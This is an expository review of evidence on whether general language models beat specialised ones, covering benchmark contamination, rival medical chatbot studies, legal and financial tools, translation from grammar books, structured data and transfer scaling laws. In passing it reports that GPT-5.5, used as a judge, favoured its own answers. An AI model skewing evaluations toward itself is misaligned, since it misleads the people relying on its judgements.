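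These scores soon went out of date as well. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports results from June for coding agents on four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. The agents could run their code any number of times before submitting it. The successful ones usually wrote a Python program that generated the code in the obscure language, and forbidding this lowered scores by up to 63 points. Using Python turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which is useful but differs from learning to write the new language directly.

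### Which evidence holds up

The evidence for learning from examples is strongest where a program generated the test at random. No training text contained the functions that Akata and colleagues used or the fruit grids in Matsutani's puzzles, but models still improved with examples. GPT-3's gain in removing stray symbols from words is probably real too, because most of the overlaps with training data that Brown and colleagues found for that task were false alarms. Its scores on old public datasets are less certain evidence, because the overlap check could not detect reworded questions and some of the gain may come from recognising a task already learned in training.

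The measured benefits of instruction tuning are also fairly reliable, because the best experiments compared the same network before and after tuning, so anything it had seen in pretraining could affect both results. The tuning data could still have contained near-copies of the held-out tasks. Iyer and colleagues inspected thousands of overlapping pairs of tasks to look for such copies, but most developers do not publish enough data for anyone to repeat the check.

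The link between compute and ability remains, and becomes more regular, when all models have had the same practice. Comparisons between models from different developers or years are much less reliable, as are claims that an ability first appears at a particular model size.

Contamination cannot explain everything the best models of late 2026 do, because they learn the rules of unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. But many models that score above 90% on the older puzzles fail at the same games, so a high score on a familiar kind of test is still poor evidence that a model can handle a new kind.

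## In fields such as medicine, do general models beat specialised ones?

A hospital choosing between a general model and a product built for doctors cares more about the quality of medical answers than about average performance across many subjects. To specialise, a developer may pretrain a model on text from one field, train a general model further on such text, or connect an unchanged model to a curated library. In the last method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Companies often combine these methods without saying which they use, so it is rarely possible to tell from a product's success which of them worked.

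### From field-specific models to GPT-4

For some years, researchers usually believed that a model trained on a field's own text would beat a general one. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes how this belief led to a series of medical models, from BioBERT, which extracted information from biomedical papers, to text generators such as BioGPT and Meditron.

In finance, the data company Bloomberg followed the same idea in 2023 with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published results with GPT-4's in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. On ConvFinQA, a series of linked questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right without demonstrations, while BloombergGPT got 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly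 better at picking out names. It had no instruction tuning, so its low score on ConvFinQA doesn't prove that the financial text was useless.

Medicine followed a similar course. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was the standard test. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5% in May 2023. Six months later, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without changing its weights. As *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* explains, their method, Medprompt, combined three techniques:

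1. For each question, it chose suitable solved questions as demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations included reasoning that the model had written itself.
3. The model answered several times with the options in a different order, and the program combined the answers.

*OpenMedLM* reported in 2024 that good prompting could also beat medical fine-tuning in open models.

Specialised models still did better in some comparisons. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model built for gastroenterology at 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. But GastroGPT's developers ran the comparison themselves, on only ten simulated cases, and newer models have long since replaced the general models it was compared with.

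### General models ahead in the NYU study

The question became a public dispute on 12 June 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published a study by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They compared two clinical products with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search. One of the clinical products, OpenEvidence, is a free search engine that answers doctors' questions with references to medical journals. The other, UpToDate Expert AI, is a chatbot from the company behind the clinical reference work UpToDate.

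An earlier version of the study, by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, had reached the same conclusion with older general models and two public tests. Its reviewers objected that models might have seen those tests in training and that no physician had judged the answers. The final version therefore has three parts:

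- *MedQA*: 500 multiple-choice questions.
- *HealthBench*: 500 requests for health advice from a benchmark made by OpenAI. A panel of three language models scored each answer against a list of criteria.
- *Real queries*: 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them.

The MedQA and HealthBench scores below are from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' ratings are from the journal's *Peer Review File*:

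| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summaries | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models beat both products on all three tests, but the evidence from the two public ones is weak. On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is three questions out of 500, which could easily be luck. Gemini's lead is 39 questions, but some of that could be because the questions were in its training data.

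HealthBench has a further problem, because the three judges were the same three general models the study was testing. OpenEvidence also complained, in a post quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, that one of its answers had scored 20% worse for lacking a specific email header. Timing may have mattered too, because at least some of the clinical products' answers to the public tests dated from September to November 2025, while the general models answered in February 2026.

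Vishwanath and colleagues treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence. Twelve physicians scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians scoring each answer. They often disagreed about individual answers, usually by one point, but all 12 rated the general models above the clinical products overall.

OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If its overall rating is a simple average of the four qualities, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. In optional notes on poor answers, the physicians made 18 complaints about disorganisation, 13 of them about OpenEvidence. They noted four factual errors in its answers, compared with three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. So OpenEvidence's presentation probably explains a good part of the gap. UpToDate's problem was partly different, since it refused to answer 19% of the queries. The systems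 did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

### OpenEvidence ahead in the second study

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison three days after the NYU study appeared. Less than two weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) released a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. It compares OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which again had web search. The 620 questions were ones doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June, lightly reworded to protect privacy.

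The raters were 149 physicians who judged questions from their own specialties. They saw two anonymous answers side by side and decided which was better on each of five qualities, or whether the two were about equal. The main measure was the *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three:

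| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy reflects which answers physicians preferred, not how many more questions it got right. Many of the preferences were slight, and the lead shrank to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better".

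Answer length also influenced the ratings. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy deficit disappeared in the few where its answer was longer. But length cannot explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence was still 17.2 points ahead on accuracy when its answer was shorter.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | NYU study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions from | Users of a hospital's internal GPT | Users of OpenEvidence |
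| Raters | 12 physicians, not known to match the topic | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scoring of real questions | Each answer on its own | Two answers side by side |
| Risk of contamination | High on the public tests, low on the real queries | Low, though OpenEvidence had received the original questions |
| Access to clinical products | By hand, in a browser | Through a programming interface |
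| Role of OpenEvidence | None | Supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters |

In each study, the real questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind performed better. Doctors probably send different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who had no part in the NYU study, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that NYU's doctors asked short questions, while the second study's questions were far longer. Question length looks doubtful as an explanation, because the 20 randomly chosen examples in the second paper are each a single sentence or phrase, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

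The source of the questions cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy in that comparison, although it had trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points on HealthBench in the NYU study. Scoring is one possible reason, since HealthBench's fixed criteria may reward things that specialists don't value. The use of language models as judges is a less likely reason. When GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeated the physicians' comparisons, they generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, though they ranked the others differently and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the two studies.

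OpenEvidence's role is the main weakness of the second study. The company recruited the raters by emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Doctors who answer such an email may differ from those who don't, and about half of the raters already used the product. Its lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among users and 22.6 among the rest, so familiarity seems to explain only part of the lead. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, and they fixed their analysis in advance and published all the questions, answers and ratings. The NYU team published only a sample of its 100 queries.

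OpenEvidence in turn accused the NYU team of a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It also asked the journal to retract the study. Oermann replied that the authors stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required. As Kucharski notes, outsiders cannot check claims about private events. A conflict could have influenced which 100 queries the team chose, but it could hardly have influenced the individual ratings, because the physicians didn't know which system had written each answer.

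Although the company criticised exam scores, it has also promoted its own. It had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam, and it later announced that its new model Darwin was the first to get every MedQA question right, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports. Exam questions are also unlike much of what doctors ask. A study in the medical journal JAMA, which the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) summarises, classified 271 million questions that were put to the product. About 33% concerned treatment and only 14% diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the doctor's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot, so there is good reason to have specialists judge the answers, as the second study did.

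### What neither study measured

Both studies compare finished products that look things up, so neither isolates the effect of specialised training. OpenEvidence says it trains its product only on medical literature, but it hasn't published the design. The product's lead on source quality could come entirely from a better library or search program, and its low rating for clarity could come from instructions about format. To measure the effect of specialised training, researchers would have to compare the same base model with and without that training. Feng and colleagues conclude only that engineering a product for its users can improve it.

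A third comparison, NOHARM, has the same limitation but measures how often following a system's advice would seriously harm a patient. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network collected about 1,100 real cases and 13,000 judgements from physicians. According to Palmer, four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while the general models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* that 76.6% of harmful errors across all the systems were omissions, such as a missing recommendation.

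This is stronger evidence for the clinical products than the second study, because no company ran the survey. It may still overstate how well they perform. The researchers had first tested the products by hand on 100 of the questions and sent each company its own results. They also published sample cases and the scoring rules before the final test. A company could have used this information to prepare. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected to what he called "re-tests" when Doximity, a competitor, came first. The differences between the four clinical products were not significant. UpToDate did not take part.

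### The wider evidence in medicine and science

Larger comparisons of models, rather than finished products, mostly favour big general models. BRIDGE tested 95 models on 87 tasks, from triage to billing, based on real clinical text in nine languages, and larger models tended to do better. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, even the best proprietary models were unreliable on everyday clinical documents.

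In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. Only Google's MedGemma-27B came close to the top, often ranking second. The paper warns that this isn't evidence against medical training, since the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. The same caution applies to SEE, a benchmark on which science models averaged 25.0% and general models 37.3%, because those averages also reflect the models' size and age.

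Specialised models do better in some areas than in others. On the MEDSYN benchmark, medical models lead in cardiology and respiratory cases. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat considerably larger general models on some medical imaging tasks. Its 4-billion-parameter version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A small specialised model may therefore be the better choice for a hospital that must run a model on its own computers, even if the largest general models score higher.

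### Law and finance

In law, retrieval has given specialised products a clear advantage over a general model without it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a *hallucination* if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and GPT-4 on 43%. GPT-4 could not search for cases, so the result reflects the value of a legal library more than the value of legal training. It is also weak evidence about current general models, which are more capable and can search the web.

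In finance, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, trained a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 60,000 examples of financial reasoning. The general model DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of these examples, so Fin-R1 learned much of its financial reasoning from a general model. Fin-R1 averaged 75.2 on five financial tests, compared with 78.2 for DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100 times as many parameters. It beat DeepSeek-R1 on two of the tests, FinQA and ConvFinQA, but its training data included examples from both collections, so its lead there may come from practice on the same type of question.

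## Where do prompted general models fall short on narrow tasks?

Medicine, law and finance have large public literatures, so a general model's pretraining data includes a good deal about them. Many tasks are narrower, and the prompt has to make up for something that pretraining did not provide. A firm may sort its records into its own categories, a text may be in a language or notation that is rare in pretraining data, or the data may have a structure that is hard to represent in plain text, such as that of a molecule or a pipe network.

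### Private labelling schemes

GPT-3.5 sorted maintenance phrases badly largely because the name of one category gave little idea of what belonged in it. Newer models can have similar trouble. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, fine-tuned three general models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to judge whether evidence supports a health claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The training examples came from one of two collections, SciFact or HealthVer, with 1,008 from each. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received instructions but no demonstrations, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning. The scores are F1, averaged over the three labels:

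| Model | Fine-tuned on | SciFact | HealthVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 85.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | – | 77.9 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | HealthVer | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | SciFact | 86.4 | 36.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | HealthVer | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SciFact | 86.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HealthVer | 37.9 | 53.6 |

Every fine-tuned model beat GPT-5 on the collection it was trained on. Fine-tuning cost about 35 cents per model. A thousand predictions cost 3 cents with a fine-tuned model and 58 cents with GPT-5.

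The SciFact result is weaker than it looks because every open claim in that collection has an empty evidence field, so a model can recognise these claims without reading any text. All three fine-tuned models learned this shortcut and scored 100 on the label. Without that label, the average F1 is about 87 for GPT-4o, 83 for Mistral and 82 for GPT-5. In HealthVer, open claims come with inconclusive evidence, and the SciFact-trained Mistral scored only 20 on them.

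The HealthVer result is sounder, but it reflects a difference in labelling convention as well as in skill. GPT-5 recognised only 8.8% of the supported claims and labelled far too many claims open. The people who wrote the labels partly decided how much evidence counts as support, and GPT-5 seems to have required more than they did. A few demonstrations might have corrected this, but Kumar did not try any. All the fine-tuned models did worse than GPT-4o outside their own collection.

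Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026), in *IndoNutriQA*, found the opposite ranking. Their benchmark contains 911 questions and answers about nutrition reports from Indonesian hospitals. Three nutritionists wrote the answers, using the same eight questions for every patient. Some models trained on 637 of the pairs, while others received only a prompt. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, on 137 test questions:

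| Model | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 55.6 | – |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 42.6 | 54.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 50.3 | – |
| Sahabat-AI 8B (Indonesian) | 26.8 | 43.3 | – |
| Best IndoBERT model | – | – | 36.3 |
| mT5 | – | – | 7.8 |

With five demonstrations, Llama beat the best fine-tuned model by 19 points. The IndoBERT models can only extract a passage from the report, and 8.7% of the reference answers appear in it word for word, so even a perfect extraction model could not have reproduced most of them. mT5 can write freely, but 637 examples were evidently too few for it to learn to write clinical prose.

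Fatyanosa and colleagues think the demonstrations mainly taught the models the style of the answers. The share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 0.7% to 16.8%, which fits that view. A nutrition diagnosis must also follow a format known as PES, which states the problem, its cause, and the signs or symptoms. Experts found that six of the 50 model answers they reviewed broke this format, most often because the model treated the S as "solusi", Indonesian for "solution". None of the automatic measures detected this mistake.

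The type of answer probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Kumar's models had to learn to distinguish three labels from an average of 336 examples per label. The Indonesian models had about 80 examples per question and had to produce or find an answer averaging several dozen words. The fine-tuned models also differed. Kumar's were general language models about the same size as those that did well when prompted in the Indonesian study. Neither study compared fine-tuning with demonstrations on the same model, which would be the most informative test.

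Fine-tuning does not always outperform prompting on tasks with fixed labels, because the training labels also have to be correct. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares models on sorting patients' messages into self-care, routine appointment, urgent review and emergency. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.475 with 12 demonstrations, while BioBERT, fine-tuned on 700 messages, reached 0.378, though the margins of error overlap.

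Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had labelled those 700 messages using a detailed guideline with decision rules and worked examples. When the researchers checked Sonnet's labels on the 300 test messages, they changed 38% of them, so BioBERT had probably learned a distorted version of the scheme. The check suggests that even a long guideline may not be enough for a strong model to apply a private scheme as its designers would.

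### Learning a language from a grammar book

Translation quality depends heavily on how much text in a language a model was trained on. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and a panel of models judged how much of the meaning survived. Quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, which ranges from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian. Rare languages are at less of a disadvantage in newer models.

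The same models were poor at spotting grammatical errors. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most errors were faulty sentences accepted as correct. Linguists chose the sentences because current models found them difficult, so the score exaggerates how often a model would miss an ordinary mistake.

A language with little written text may still have a detailed grammar. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,904 languages with a grammar of at least 300 pages. Tanzer and colleagues used this idea to build a test with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written text. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its prompt, and must translate new sentences.

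In one study, the best system scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang on chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. A linguist with the same materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole grammar book, later scored 59.1 and seemed to have learned the language by reading its grammar.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations, and gave each part to the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores are on chrF++, which also takes account of whole words and their order:

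| In the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples took up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of the improvement in translation. Adding the explanations raised the score by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and did not raise it for translation into English. The gain into Kalamang nearly disappeared when Aycock and colleagues presented the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss. Across all the prompts they tried, the score closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Gemini already had some ability in Guarani, and giving it the whole book lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2.

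Fine-tuning was an alternative that needed little compute. A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained for an hour on the book's sentence pairs, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini given the whole book. It scored only 28.6 when translating into English.

The Kalamang test had only 50 short sentences in each direction and no fluent speakers to judge the output. Shaw and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, and asked native speakers to rate the translations. They suspected that a grammar might help with sentences unlike the book's own examples, so they included a set about health and humanitarian aid. Translated sentences were still the most useful material. The grammar alone helped but did not produce adequate translations. The models were better at conveying meaning than at writing natural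 Kanuri.

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) tested whether models can apply written rules by inventing pairs of languages, each defined completely by formal rules. One rule might state that the verb comes before the object in one language and after it in the other. With small sets of rules and short sentences, GPT-5 translated almost perfectly from the rules alone. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It also fell when the target language's verbs had to agree with their subjects, and when the language used a less common script. A different word order made almost no difference.

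Accuracy also fell as sentences got longer, partly because Petty and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if every word was right. A longer sentence therefore gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

A grammar book is harder to use than these formal rules, since it is much longer, leaves many things unstated and describes the language in prose meant for linguists. Training can improve how a model uses such material. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on seven rarely written languages and four varieties of Romansh. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. One copy of the model imitated correct translations, and another received its chrF score as a reward. These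 are the scores, here from 0 to 1, with the full prompt:

| Test languages | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh varieties in the training data | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Kalamang | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Wolof | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Guarani | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Average of five new languages | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Imitation worked best for languages in the training data but made the model worse at most new ones. Reinforcement learning improved the model on all the new languages, though its scores on them were still low. Huan and colleagues had found the same contrast between the two methods when they trained models on mathematics. When Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested without the dictionary, the score for translation into Kalamang fell by 0.08. It fell by 0.07 without the sentences and by less than 0.02 without the grammar.

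The Javanese and Sundanese experiments showed that a much longer prompt helps only up to a point for a language with some text of its own. *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested 1,600 languages and found that general models could often interpret a language they could not write. Specialised translation models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general model with 70 billion.

### Tables, graphs and molecules

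To give a language model a table or a molecule, someone has to write it out as a string of text. Rezaee's review of 186 papers asks what such a string loses. It covers nine kinds of data, including these five:

| Data | Where language models compete | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | With only a handful of labelled rows | With more rows, when decision trees overtake them at lower cost |
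| Graphs | Filling gaps in collections of facts, given written descriptions | When the wording changes but the graph does not |
| Time series | No clear case | In forecasting, where the language model often adds nothing |
| Molecules | After training on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings | In smaller string-based models, which miss rings and branches |
| Proteins | No clear case | When a task depends on three-dimensional shape |

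A *graph* is a set of points with links between them, such as pumps connected by pipes. Listing the links in a different order doesn't change the graph. Specialised graph networks ignore that order by design, whereas a language model reads a sequence and may answer differently when the order changes. In one experiment that Rezaee describes, Fatemi and colleagues kept the graph, task and model the same and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

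The evidence on time series is more direct. Tan and colleagues took three forecasting systems built around language models and removed or replaced the language model. Across 13 datasets, the altered systems were more accurate in most comparisons and needed up to a thousand times less computing time. Shuffling the input values hardly changed the original systems' forecasts, even though a forecast should depend on the order of past values.

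Some of the successes have other explanations. The best text-based system for filling in missing facts in a knowledge base had access to written descriptions that the specialised systems did not. The successful molecule model was trained only on molecules, so its results are evidence that a model can infer structure from strings, but not that prompting a general model works.

Rezaee finds better evidence for language models that operate specialised tools. One such system, which selects and refines other machine-learning models, won medals in 64% of the data-science competitions in its evaluation. Rezaee does not count this as replacing specialised models, because the specialised models still do the calculation. The distinction may not matter much to a user who only wants an accurate forecast.

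### The missing scaling experiment

Larger language models might eventually overcome these weaknesses, but nobody has measured whether they do. Rezaee defines the quantity that such a study would need to track:

Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialised(N)

Here N is the size of the model or its training data, and the two terms are the losses of a language model and of a specialised network designed for the same structure. The language model's loss can fall without the gap narrowing. If its error rate falls from 30% to 20% and then 15% over three sizes, while the specialised network's falls from 20% to 10% and then 5%, the gap stays at 10 points. Rezaee searched for a study that had scaled both kinds of model together and found none. The closest study compared two networks, neither of them a language model, that predict the motion of rigid bodies. Only one had the symmetries of physical space built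 in.

Rezaee alone screened the review's papers, and a check against another rater gave only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coverage is uneven, with 21 references on graphs but only three on chemistry and two on protein structure. The conclusions rest on a qualitative reading, without pooled statistics. The experiments on graph wording and forecasting also used models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how large those failures are in current models.

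Specialisation can also come from training data instead of the network's design. MachineLearningLM, which has the architecture of an ordinary language model, nearly matched a random forest on tabular data. A fair scaling experiment would therefore need a third model, one with an ordinary architecture and specialised training data.

### Would a different network learn a field better?

Every network has *inductive biases*, tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, tested whether different kinds of text call for different biases. They changed the *activation functions*, simple curves that transform the numbers passing through a network:

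1. They trained several small transformers together on one dataset and let the training adjust the shape of the curves, which all the models shared.
2. They froze the curves, which 128 numbers describe completely, and discarded the rest of the models.
3. They trained new models from scratch with these curves, on the same dataset or a different one, and compared them with standard transformers.

After more than 6,000 training runs, curves tuned to a particular dataset improved learning on that dataset in all seven cases, which covered web pages, stories, program code and school mathematics. Curves tuned on ordinary language usually helped with code too and did no harm in mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics worked worse than the standard ones on language and code, and most did not carry over from one type of mathematics question to another. Curves tuned on text with its tokens scrambled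 worked very badly, so the useful curves must have captured more than how often each token occurs.

These findings are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who reported that a network's design hardly affected how its losses on different texts were related. A design can speed up learning on one kind of text without changing that relation.

Teney and colleagues' models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and most of the comparisons measured perplexity instead of task performance. The advantage may disappear in models large enough to learn the same patterns from data. Earlier work by Teney's group gives some reason to doubt this, because learned curves improved generalisation in arithmetic and string manipulation in ways that more data or parameters did not.

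## What does further training on a field's own data add?

Comparing a general model with a copy trained further on the field's material can isolate the effect of specialised training, which comparing finished medical products could not do. Developers train such copies in two main ways. Fine-tuning uses labelled examples, such as the pump firm's sorted notes, and sometimes needs only a few hundred. Continued pretraining uses ordinary text from the field, usually millions or billions of tokens.

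Either method can make a model worse at other tasks (*catastrophic forgetting*). Training lowers the loss only on the new material, so it can change weights that other tasks depend on. Instruction following is especially at risk in continued pretraining, because journal articles contain hardly any requests with replies. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing some general text into the new material (*replay*) or by averaging the new weights with the original ones (*merging*).

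A university department can carry out a small adaptation. Pak and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, adapted open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters to industrial 3D printing. They used about 57 million tokens of text and images from 1,704 journal articles. Each of the three training stages took about 36 hours on three graphics cards. They reduced the computing needed with *low-rank adaptation*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction is the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain 128 times fewer numbers.

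### How much field data does pretraining replace?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of general pretraining in units of field data. Their field was the programming language Python. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They called the second stage fine-tuning, but it was next-token prediction, so it corresponds to continued pretraining here. Then they worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss as a pretrained model of the same size. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a power law:

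D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in the second stage, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary. D_T, the *effective data transferred*, is the amount of extra Python that pretraining replaces. For models pretrained on English, the fitted constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel. N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model actually received. The measured curves put the figure nearer 1,000 in this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. The same calculation for larger amounts of Python gives:

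| Python available (characters) | Extra Python that pretraining replaces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

The ratio falls because α is well below 1. With ten times as much Python, the amount replaced grows by only half, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of 6.6. A plausible reason is that English text can teach a model some of what it would otherwise learn early in its Python training, such as the meaning of comments and variable names, but not Python's finer rules.

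With a small, fixed amount of Python training data, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold helped about as much as increasing the amount of Python data a hundredfold.

Pretraining on related material helped more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the worked example, this raises D_T to about 546 million characters, almost four times its value with English alone. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger gain, and concluded that training on the target material is much better if enough of it exists.

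When Python data was abundant, pretraining could even hurt performance. Small pretrained models never caught up with small models trained from scratch, even with 10 to 100 times as much data as a model of that size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect *ossification*. They had not tuned the training settings for the second stage, so better settings might have removed it.

They also extrapolated the law to GPT-3, which is a hundred times larger than their own models. By this estimate, 300 characters of examples would multiply the effective data by 2.8, which might help explain why few-shot prompts worked so well. The estimate is speculative, since it treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them.

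### How should a developer split a training budget?

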